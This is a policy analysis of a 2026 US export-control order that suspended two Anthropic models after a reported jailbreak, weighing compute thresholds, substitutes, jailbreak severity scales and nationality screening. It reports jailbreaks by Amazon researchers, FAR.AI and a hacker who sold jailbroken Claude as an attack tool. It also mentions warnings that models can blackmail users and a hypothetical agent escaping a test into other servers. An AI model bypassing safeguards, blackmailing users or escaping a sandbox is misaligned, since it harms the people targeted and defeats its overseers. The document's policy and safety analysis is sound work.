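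More generally, if a model takes C operations to train today and that number falls by a factor of g each year, an equally capable model will fall below a threshold T after log(C/T) / log(g) years. For model A that is log 3 / log 2, or about 19 months. BIS could lower the threshold to keep up, but then it would also control more old and weak models. It could set a different threshold for each year of training, but it would need to know how fast efficiency was improving, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

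As computers became faster, a 40-bit key protected less, so a fixed limit on encryption grew stricter for customers, who demanded that the government raise it. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, grows laxer with time, and developers who benefit from that have no reason to complain.

The exemption for open-weight models created another moving boundary, because it also covered any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This made sense, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than what anyone can download. But a foreign company could then free American models from the license requirement by publishing a stronger open model. An American developer could also avoid the requirement by publishing its own weights, and nobody could get them back afterward.

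The threshold also did not account for safeguards. A count of training operations would put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same side of the threshold, although Anthropic considered only one of them safe for the public.

Nobody found out how well the entry worked, because BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, but the entry stayed on the control list until November 2026. For about 18 months, developers reading the control list would have found a license requirement that BIS had told its staff to ignore.

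### How much publication helped

The numerical limits let people tell whether a product needed a license without asking an official. A programmer could count the bits in a key, and a developer could count training operations. A company with a borderline hacking tool had no such number to check, but it could read the published definition and argue about whether the tool met it. In June 2026, Anthropic's competitors had no comparable limit or definition to consult.

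But a published rule without criteria for approval tells a company that it needs a license, not whether it will get one, and Bernstein's judges objected chiefly to uncertainty about approval. A rule can also take effect without warning, because Congress exempts BIS's rules from the usual notice requirements. BIS chose to ask for comments on its intrusion-software proposal, but exporters of the imagery software got no notice.

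The definitions failed in two ways, and it is hard to avoid both. If officials choose something easy to measure, such as training operations or the presence of a graphical interface, the control misses the danger or matches it less well over time. If they describe the dangerous ability, as they did with intrusion software, the control also restricts people who use it for defense. In 2021, BIS tried to solve this by asking whether the owner of the target system had given permission. The provider of an AI model can seldom know this when a user asks the model to look for flaws in code.

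The imagery entry weakens one defense of the June letter, that only a private order could have worked quickly enough. Commerce made that AI control effective on the day it was published. To publish a similar entry for Fable 5, it would have needed the agreement of the Defense and State departments. An entry in this class may identify an item by its model number, so Commerce could have named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without describing what made them dangerous. Other developers would have learned little from such an entry about whether their own models might be next. A broader description would have helped them more, but officials who had first heard of the jailbreak a day earlier may not have been able to write one.

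## Which risks a control on foreign access can reduce

Whether Commerce controls a model by private letter or by public entry, a company needs a license only when it sends a controlled item abroad or makes it available to a foreign person. An export control can therefore reduce a risk only if the harm depends on such a transfer. This can be the case when someone steals the weights or hands them to a foreign buyer, or when foreign governments or criminals misuse a model over the internet. But Americans can also misuse a model, and a model can do damage that no user intended, without any transfer to a foreign person.

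### Stolen and transferred weights

Export controls apply most clearly to model weights, because sending them abroad means transferring a file. BIS can refuse permission, or grant it on condition that the recipient secures the file. Nobody can recall a copy once it has leaked, so refusing one transfer may prevent years of misuse.

A license requirement does little to prevent theft of the weights, however. An employee tempted to sell them may fear prosecution under export law, but would already be risking prison for theft. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into the developer's network has little to fear from either law. The developer's security matters far more, and the June order did nothing to improve it.

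Export controls also generally miss weights that a developer has published. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that Chinese research institutions affiliated with the People's Liberation Army used Llama, Meta's publicly downloadable model, to build a tool that gathers and processes intelligence for military decisions. Because the weights were public, the institutions did not need to steal them or open an account with an American company.

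### Misuse from abroad

Lutnick based the June letter on the danger of foreign military intelligence, a danger that is real in general. The American Action Forum cites reports that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have used commercial AI models to advance their military capabilities and refine their cyberattacks. A license requirement makes such use harder, because a foreign intelligence agency has to pose as someone else and may lose its account at any time.

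Intelligence agencies are unusually good at posing as someone else, though. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people register for an AI service with an email address, without giving their nationality. They can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), a cheap service that makes their traffic appear to come from another country. An agency may also prefer not to send its plans to an American company's servers, where the company can monitor them. If an open-weight model is good enough for the job, the agency can run it privately instead.

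Criminals may be easier to keep out, since many have less money and skill, but they can share access. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. If Trim was a foreign person, which the language alone doesn't prove, an effective license requirement could have blocked the account behind the tool. But Trim's customers would not need their own accounts, so one person who evades the control can sell the model's help to many who could not evade it themselves.

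### Harm without a foreign transfer

A control on foreign access does not cover an American who uses an American model to attack a hospital in Ohio, because nothing is exported. Americans can also help foreigners get around a control. The R Street Institute notes that the June directive did not stop an American from questioning the model and forwarding its answers abroad. Other laws may forbid this if an answer contains controlled technology, but the company running the model would seldom know it had happened.

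Models can also cause harm by themselves, especially when they work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a developer in California tests an agent's hacking skills, and the agent breaks out of the test and into another company's servers. A license requirement for foreign access would not apply, because there is no foreign customer and no copy of the weights was sent abroad.

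Developers worry about such accidents. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, has warned that models can hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). Cutting off foreign customers would reduce such accidents only by reducing the number of people running the model, because an agent working for a company in Texas is no less likely to go wrong than one in Toronto.

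### Why officials might use it anyway

In an emergency, an imperfect power that officials already have may be better than a well-designed one that Congress has not granted. In June 2026, ECRA was in force, Commerce had staff who knew how to use it, violations carried criminal penalties, and the letter worked within hours.

Acting quickly matters because the harm from a hacking tool may stay hidden for a long time. An attacker can use a model to find flaws in a bank's software in June and exploit them in December. Withdrawing the model once the bank notices won't help, because the attacker already knows the flaws. Officials who wait for proof of harm will often act too late. If they act early and turn out to be wrong, they can lift the order, as Lutnick did after 18 days.

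Officials also had reason to doubt that any developer's safeguards would hold. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model card for Fable 5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, reports that the same institute got past its safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days on longer tasks. Anthropic says that nobody found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the institute's method presumably worked on only a limited range of requests, but a cautious official could still expect someone to find a worse jailbreak.

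According to an Axios report repeated in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official gave the more specific reason that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is the most persuasive version of the government's case because it assumes only that a short delay gives defenders time to repair their systems, not that a license requirement can keep determined spies out forever.

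But that plan works only if the model is unavailable to everyone, because an attacker could use an American account. Transformer argues that the government wanted this, and that it used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models off. The official's remark fits that reading but doesn't prove what Lutnick intended. The official did not mention that the order took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing's defenders for at least two weeks of the time it was supposed to gain.

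### The three considerations in ECRA

Congress requires agencies to consider three factors when they identify emerging technologies under ECRA: how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. In *AI Export Controls*, a note in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Cremean (2025) treats these factors as a balancing test for AI.

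Export controls can restrict access to advanced chips fairly effectively. According to Cremean, China had about 7% of the world semiconductor market in 2023, while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produced 94% of chipmaking equipment. Those three governments can therefore restrict most of the supply if they agree. Software has no comparable bottleneck. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that agencies have declined to impose substantial ones for that reason.

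She wrote before the June order, and about AI software in general. A particular model may still have an ability that nothing else has, and a control on that model could then be worthwhile until something else matches it. So the first consideration depends on whether people who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have got the same help elsewhere.

### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic tested this after the order by giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Its older model Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of them, and all eight models that Anthropic names produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. Kimi K2.7 matters most for export control because it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot and has open weights,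 so no American order can withdraw it.

The result, though it comes from the company that wanted the order lifted, is strong evidence about Amazon's findings but weak evidence about the models' other abilities. The testers knew that the code contained flaws, and a model that finds a flaw in a file it is given might not have picked that file out of thousands. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so a jailbreak that unlocked those abilities might have no substitute.

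Anthropic reported that CAISI praised Fable 5's safeguards. That praise concerns how hard the model is to misuse and doesn't show whether Kimi or GPT-5.5 has the same abilities.

Outside security experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their open letter, in which they called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good." As evidence, they listed other models with similar abilities, which according to SC Media were GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and patches vulnerabilities, was unrestricted.

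The signatories use such tools every day, so their judgment deserves weight, but it isn't a controlled test, and many of them wanted their tools back. Not all of them opposed regulation. AI Village, a community of hackers and researchers that helped draft the letter, accepts in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that countries have a right to regulate their companies.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once advised on the Wassenaar controls, looked at research Anthropic had given her on bypassing Fable 5. The researchers had asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but they then used "a multistep and manual process" to make it write scripts that could test whether a patch worked. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and check the repair.

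*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later, broader test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but the gap closed when Booz Allen used a cheap harness, software that directs a model's work and gives it tools. If the experts meant that Mythos had no lead, they were too dismissive, but a competent group could apparently overcome that lead with a little engineering. The test took place months after the June order, so it doesn't show how many substitutes existed on June 12.

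A would-be attacker also needs a model that will answer harmful requests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by the AI company Scale with 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave an answer that broke the testers' rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

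Closed models can be substitutes too if their safeguards are weak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes attempts by the research group FAR.AI to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI failed to jailbreak Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It published this in late July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so the result doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done in June. It does suggest that an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to another American model.

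The evidence suggests that nearly everything Amazon's technique unlocked was available elsewhere, including from a model beyond American control. It is much less clear whether the same is true of Mythos 5's full abilities. The June order covered both models, but ECRA's first consideration supports the order far more strongly for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5 with working safeguards.

### Effects on American development

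The second consideration is hard to judge from an order that lasted 18 days, but chip controls have a longer record. Cremean reports that after the controls of October 2022, the affected American chip companies lost about 2.5% of their stock market value, or $130 billion, and that the drop persisted for 20 days. The companies ended relationships with Chinese companies and did not find equally profitable ones elsewhere. Chip companies and AI developers both fund research from their sales, so a long control on foreign access could slow the development of the next American model.

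Supporters of the chip controls answer that the restrictions also give American companies time to extend their lead. Controls on models could do the same, because a foreign laboratory that can't use a model can't distill it. However, a control that applied only to such laboratories would be enough to prevent this.

Research could also suffer. The American Action Forum warned that an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act might require universities to get licenses before their foreign students could use controlled chips, models and cloud services. It notes that higher education carries out 46% of basic research in the United States.

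### How much misuse a control can prevent

For the third consideration, a simple calculation helps. An export control on access prevents a case of misuse only if the user is a foreign person, has no adequate substitute, and cannot evade the control. So:

risk removed = foreign share of misuse × share without a substitute × share who cannot evade

Suppose people would misuse a model 1,000 times in a year, and foreign persons would account for 600 of those cases. If 10% of the foreign cases depend on something no other model can do, a control on foreign access could prevent at most 60. If the users in 70% of those 60 cases can't get around the control, it prevents 42, or about 4% of the total. If 90% of the foreign cases depend on something no other model can do, and users in 70% of those can't get around the control, it prevents 378, or about 38% of the total.

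Nobody knows the true values, so the table uses a range of illustrative ones to show which factors matter. For a total shutdown, the first and last factors are both 1, because the control also covers Americans and there is no service left for anyone to access by evading it.

| Situation | Share of misuse covered | Share without a substitute | Share who cannot evade | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
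| Foreign users barred, many substitutes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Foreign users barred, few substitutes | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 38% |
| Foreign users barred, few substitutes, easy evasion | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 11% |
| Foreign users barred, few substitutes, no evasion | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 54% |
| Model shut off for everyone, many substitutes | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Model shut off for everyone, few substitutes | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |

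With these numbers, a rule about foreign users can prevent at most 60% of misuse, even if it works perfectly. Substitutes make the largest difference, because if other models can do almost everything the restricted model can, even a total shutdown prevents little misuse. Anthropic's tests indicated that this was true of the technique in Amazon's report, whereas officials believed the technique had opened abilities few other models had, so the two sides could have agreed on the formula and still disagreed about the order.

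The calculation probably overstates the control's effect by treating the three factors as unrelated. The people who most need a model's unique abilities are likely to be skilled groups with difficult targets, and they are also the best at evading a control. In the first example, if only 20% of the 60 cases without a substitute involve users who can't evade the control, it prevents 12 cases (about 1% of the total) instead of 42. A novice with a simple target is easier to keep out, but can often get by with a weaker model.

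Counting cases can also understate a control's benefit. One attack that shuts down a power grid may do more harm than hundreds of petty frauds. If the cases without a substitute are the worst ones, preventing 4% of cases could prevent a much larger share of the damage. Shares of expected harm would be better inputs to the formula, but they are even harder to estimate.

An access control also becomes less useful as rivals catch up. If the share without a substitute starts at 0.9 and halves every six months, the 38% falls to 19% after half a year and to about 9% after a year. The control is therefore most useful early, which fits the official's plan to keep the models locked down for a few weeks better than it fits a license requirement that lasts "until further notice."

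The formula leaves out people who use the model for defense. Law-abiding users don't try to evade a control, so for them the last factor is close to 1. If foreigners make up the same share of defenders as of attackers, and have the same substitutes, the control in the first example removes 6% of defensive use and 4% of misuse. The control could still be worthwhile if one attack does more harm than one act of defense prevents. But Oathout and colleagues write that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, so 6% of defensive use could involve many more people than 4% of misuse.

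### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The number of substitutes an attacker has depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. In June the government and Anthropic had no common way to describe what a jailbreak unlocks. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic outlined a scoring system for jailbreaks that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

The draft that Anthropic then published, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the points:

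- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
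- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, graders rate the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. They may raise the final level above the total, for instance if the developer cannot fix the flaw quickly, but they may not lower it.

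Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and attackers can find it without the model.

On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's technique is CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it unlocked. If a grader thought Anthropic's tests were too narrow and gave the technique a point or two for capability gain, it would also get some points for breadth, since it exposed several vulnerabilities. It would probably score low on ease of weaponization if the manual process that Moussouris described was Amazon's. Amazon reported the technique privately, which suggests a low score for discoverability. But CNAS says that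 researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. If they found the same method independently, it was easier to discover than Amazon's private report suggests.

Officials who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities would have scored it very differently, starting with the highest mark for capability gain. The scale doesn't resolve that disagreement, but it shows that testing whether the technique lets Fable 5 complete tasks that otherwise only Mythos 5 can do would.

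The government's view has some basis in Anthropic's own categories. The company says that the technique reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution. Yet in the draft it lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it wants Fable 5 to block, and in one case Amazon's researchers got the model to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic can answer that even Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. That is a good argument that the failure added little danger, but the safeguard still failed to stop something of a kind Anthropic meant it to stop.

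Measuring everything against existing tools can also discourage developers from fixing dangerous models. Suppose three companies release equally dangerous models, and someone jailbreaks all of them. Each company could score its own jailbreak as zero, because an attacker could get the same help from the other two models. Each score would be accurate on its own, since repairing only one model would achieve little, but no company would have a reason to repair its model first. Developers would also have to decide whether a rival's model counts as an available tool if an attacker must first spend $300 to break its safeguards.

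While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a different test with four criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the material produced by a jailbreak is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. "Depth", which has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft, is how long a jailbreak lasts. A jailbreak that lasts through a conversation or an agent's long task can do far more damage than one that works for a single reply.

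The larger difference is that Anthropic's draft could leave a developer to judge its own product, while CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and match the response to the risk. The mildest response would be a repair, and more severe ones would include limiting access to users with verified identities or cutting off the public. Comparing models this way in June could have shown officials whether Fable 5 was a special case before they restricted it.

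The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI developers set up to work on safety, has since proposed a jailbreak rating system modeled on CVSS, the scale that security teams use for ordinary software flaws (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, November 10, 2026). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four criteria. The proposal doesn't bind Commerce, so Lutnick or a successor could still act on a low-scoring jailbreak.

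None of these criteria depends on the user's nationality. A severe jailbreak gives the same abilities to an attacker in Ohio as to one in Moscow, so a high score is a reason to repair the model or withdraw it from everyone. To justify restricting only foreign users, officials would also need evidence that most of the danger came from abroad and that the provider could distinguish foreign users from domestic ones.

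## Why a rule about foreign users shut out everyone

On June 12 Anthropic had no way to tell foreign users from domestic ones. Few consumer services can, because they seldom need to check a customer's nationality. The order was also stricter than a ban on foreigners, because the license requirement that News Times quotes applied to exports "to any destination worldwide" as well as to foreign persons. Read literally, it let Anthropic serve only people who were inside the United States and were not foreign persons, which excluded both an American on holiday in Paris and a German engineer in California.

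### What a provider would have to check

To keep either model running on those terms, Anthropic would have had to link each account to one real person, determine that person's citizenship or immigration status, and locate them each time they used the model. It would have had to do the same for its own staff. Business customers were a harder problem because Anthropic deals with the company and usually knows nothing about its employees.

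The information a provider already holds doesn't settle these questions. An internet address shows, at best, which country a connection comes from. A payment card doesn't establish nationality, since American banks issue cards to foreign students and to engineers on work visas, and people with free accounts may never enter one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. But records of what people typed don't show their nationality.

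Even employers, who have to inspect their workers' documents, may not know their workers' citizenship or immigration status. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Compliance with Export Control Laws Doesn't Justify Discrimination, DOJ Says* explains that new employees choose which documents to present as proof that they may work in the United States, and that these may not show their status. A provider that asked for driver's licenses would have the same problem, because states issue them to foreign residents too. A US passport would show that a user is American, but many Americans don't have one.

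A corporate account proves even less about the person using it. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) describes Legion LegalTech as based in the United States, with Canadian developers who work from Canada. The legal test for an organization is where it is incorporated, so an American company can pass even if some of its staff would not.

### One request on its way to the model

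A hypothetical software company in Denver sells a contract-review tool that uses Fable 5 through a cloud platform that resells Anthropic's models. A clerk at a shipping firm in Chicago opens a contract in the tool and clicks "summarize".

| Step | Where a foreign person might get access | What Anthropic can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk clicks the button. | The clerk may be a foreign person, or may share a login with one. | Nothing about the clerk |
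| 2. The Denver company's server sends the request with the company's API key. | Developers abroad may use the same key for testing. | At most, a valid key that belongs to an American company |
| 3. A routing program picks a model for the task. | The program may send a foreign user's request to Fable 5 without anyone having chosen that model. | A request for Fable 5 |
| 4. The cloud platform passes the request on. | The platform may have foreign customers or support engineers. | Possibly only that the request came through the platform |
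| 5. A software agent asks Fable 5 some follow-up questions and saves the summary in a shared folder. | Colleagues in the shipping firm's Rotterdam office may give the agent tasks or open the folder. | The agent's requests, but not who reads the summary |
| 6. The Denver company logs the exchange. | A contractor abroad may read the log while looking for a fault. | Nothing |

It is unclear whether the last two steps would both count as exports. Lutnick's letter restricted the models, and someone who only reads a summary may not have had access to one. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that indirect use by foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could count as an export, as could systems that automatically forward their requests. The letter also covered transfers between or within foreign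 countries, according to the trade publication Cyber Security News, so the Rotterdam office could have created a further problem by giving a supplier in Turkey access to the tool.

The third step is easy to overlook because some products automatically adopt a supplier's newest model. A company could have started using Fable 5 on June 9 without deciding to. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for model names, aliases and fallback settings that still pointed to either model, and to check whether a vendor was routing requests to one of them. The firm also told companies to record when they cut off access and what they used instead.

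Software agents complicate the question of nationality further. An agent has no citizenship, so a provider would have to ask who gave it the task and who gets the result. If an agent works for a team of five Americans and one Canadian, its requests look the same to the provider whichever team member it is working for.

Anthropic could have required its business customers to screen their own users, but it would have had to trust what those businesses and their users said. Selling through others doesn't remove the seller's responsibility either. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a California manufacturer that used outside distributors to sell about $400,000 worth of industrial brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS still charged the manufacturer with 18 violations and set a penalty of $1.7 million, which it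 suspended.

### One million missed accounts

If 100 million accounts belong to foreign persons and a provider's screening catches 99% of them, one million still get through. The 100 million figure is plausible because Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions of people using its model, though the company has not published a breakdown by nationality. Stricter screening would let fewer foreigners through but turn away more Americans. If another 50 million accounts belong to people the provider may serve, and it wrongly rejects 2% of them, a million lawful users also lose the service.

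U.S. Code's *Penalties*, the section of ECRA on punishments, lets Commerce fine a company for each violation, up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* puts it at $374,474 after inflation. It did not rise in 2026 because, according to Vought (2026), *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data they needed. Twice the price of a $20 subscription is $40, so the fixed sum would be the maximum fine for a violation involving most users.

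| Share of foreign accounts missed | Accounts that get through | Maximum fines, at one violation per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | $374 billion |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | $37 billion |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $3.7 billion |
| 0.0001% | 100 | $37 million |

For comparison, investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Commerce would almost certainly not seek the maximum for honest mistakes. FedEx paid about $9,400 per alleged violation in its settlement. But even at that rate, a million violations would cost $9.4 billion, and Commerce might count each conversation or request as a violation, rather than each account.

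The statute requires notice and the opportunity for a hearing before any civil penalty, so Anthropic would have had a chance to defend itself before paying one. It had no such right before the order took effect.

The criminal penalties are a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. They apply only to willful violations. An executive whose company missed a forged passport would therefore be unlikely to face them, but one who reopened the model after seeing an estimate that a million foreign users would gain access would have a weaker defense.

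Commerce can also bar a violator from exporting anything that ECRA controls. If remote access is an export, as Commerce assumed in June, an AI company under that penalty could lose its foreign customers for every model the government chose to control, not only the one in dispute.

BIS was not inclined to be lenient, either. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes an official named Peters on a $252 million settlement with the chip equipment maker Applied Materials. He called it the statutory maximum and argued that the maximum fines were too low. These cases involved physical goods or technology going to listed companies, so they are a poor guide to how BIS would treat a foreign subscriber's use of a chatbot. But a company deciding within hours whether to risk a violation would still notice them.

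By comparison, suspending both models meant losing some revenue and goodwill for a period Anthropic could hope to shorten by negotiating, so it was clearly the safer course on the first night. The company may not have needed to keep every American out for the whole 18 days, since it might have reopened Fable 5 to a small group who could show US passports. Perhaps it expected a settlement before a system for checking passports was ready. Cutting off Americans also put more pressure on the administration than a purely foreign ban would have, though there is no evidence that Anthropic shut everyone out for that reason.

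### Researchers who could not use their own model

*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. The German broadcaster DW says the order could stop the company's staff in Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a CSET estimate that in July 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. An order like the one in June would bar a smaller share, because the figure includes naturalized citizens, green-card holders and Americans with foreign degrees. But the order would still bar enough people to disrupt a laboratory.

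The rule would have made it harder to repair a safeguard. For example, if a British researcher on a work visa had helped build the filter that Amazon's researchers got past, she could still have worked on a new classifier after June 12, because the letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But she could not have run Fable 5 to reproduce the bypass or check whether her repair stopped it. A colleague with the right citizenship would have had to run those tests for her.

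The June 26 letter solved only part of this problem because, as Mayer Brown notes, its exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees did not extend to Fable 5. For the last four days, the British researcher could have used the version with fewer safeguards but not the one whose safeguard needed repair. Anthropic finished its classifier anyway, but hasn't said whether the restriction slowed the work. A smaller developer with only two or three specialists in this field might have been unable to finish the repair.

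Foreign engineers at other companies worried that they would be next. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The engineers' fear had some basis, since according to Just Security, officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, and dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected.

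Kahn quotes Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, who predicted that the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers to go back to China. It is not yet clear whether he was right, and an order that lasted 18 days is a weak test. A permanent rule would give these researchers a much stronger reason to leave or not to come.

Companies that make weapons or chips have employed foreign engineers under export rules for decades. They use a technology control plan, a written procedure that specifies who may see what and how the company screens employees. Just Security proposes the same for AI laboratories, with stricter checks for more sensitive jobs. For most employees, the laboratory would check only their immigration status and government lists. Staff who test whether unreleased models can help with weapons or hacking would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts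 abroad. The few who can copy the weights or switch off safeguards would face vetting closer to that for a security clearance.

Because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains, the laboratory would also have to log its employees' prompts and the models' responses, which would be a real loss of privacy at work.

California law complicates the deeper checks. If an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate a worker, it must describe the inquiry, get written consent and let the worker request a copy of the report. A company that suspects someone of working for a foreign intelligence service would not want to hand over that report. Just Security suggests the federal government could do the sensitive part of the investigation and give the laboratory only a recommendation, but the employee would have little chance to correct a mistake.

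### What a narrower order would need

Commerce would first have to define how good a provider's screening must be. Under strict civil liability, a company that examines every passport carefully and misses 100 forgeries has still committed 100 violations. If the order instead defined compliance as taking a list of reasonable steps, a company could reopen with imperfect checks.

Identity checks, which banks already use, are the most direct way to screen out foreign users. But millions of Americans would have to upload a passport or similar document to use a program that mostly helps them write emails and code. They could no longer ask anonymously about an illness or a legal problem, and a thief who broke into the provider's records would get their documents too. Citizens without passports would have the most trouble proving their status.

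The provider could reduce this burden by asking for documents only when someone requests help with hacking. But it would need a classifier to recognize those requests, and the June order followed a report that someone had got past such a classifier.

Verified business accounts would spare the public from document checks. Commerce adopted a version of this approach on June 26. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the approved institutions included major companies and government agencies.

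Without the letter's exemption for foreign employees, an approved company could easily have broken employment law. The Department of Justice's fact sheet on export controls warns that employers generally may not hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. Mondaq's *DOJ Releases Employer Guidance to Avoid Immigration Related Discrimination* reports that General Motors paid $365,000 over its nationality checks on workers. An employer can lawfully keep a foreign worker away from a controlled item until it has a license, but it may not use the export rules as an excuse to hire only Americans. Business accounts also exclude individuals, and a small firm without a compliance officer might struggle to qualify.

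An exemption for allied countries would have helped Legion's Canadians and Anthropic's British staff. The EAR already let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a license, but Just Security points out that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A Chinese researcher with no ties to her government would still be denied access because of her nationality. The exemption would also add a screening problem, since a provider would have to distinguish a Canadian in Toronto from a Chinese student in the same building. Commerce could avoid this by exempting everyone who uses the model from an allied country, but that would also give access to anyone who can appear to be there.

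A compliance period would give the provider time to build any of these systems. BIS allowed existing data centers 90 days under its November chip rule, but officials who believed that a jailbreak had released a cyber weapon would probably not have waited that long. They could have ordered Anthropic to block connections from China, Russia and the other countries in the military-intelligence rule at once, stop new sign-ups, and check existing users over the following weeks. During those weeks, an attacker with an existing account could have kept using the model. With a very short deadline, however, a company may guess people's nationality from their names or the languages they write in, and lock out Americans whose families came from abroad.

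## What companies warned of and what happened to deployment

Fable 5 was available again after 19 days, but companies, security experts and members of Congress warned that the harm would last longer, because everyone who builds on American AI now knew that a model could become unavailable overnight. They made several separate predictions, some much better supported than others.

### Who gave the warnings

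In June, Anthropic warned that the precedent could "halt all new model deployments" across the industry, according to TechCrunch's *Disarming the Defenders*. At the time, it wanted two of its products back. It gave investors milder warnings later, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed publicly on October 26 in its *Form S-1* (2026).

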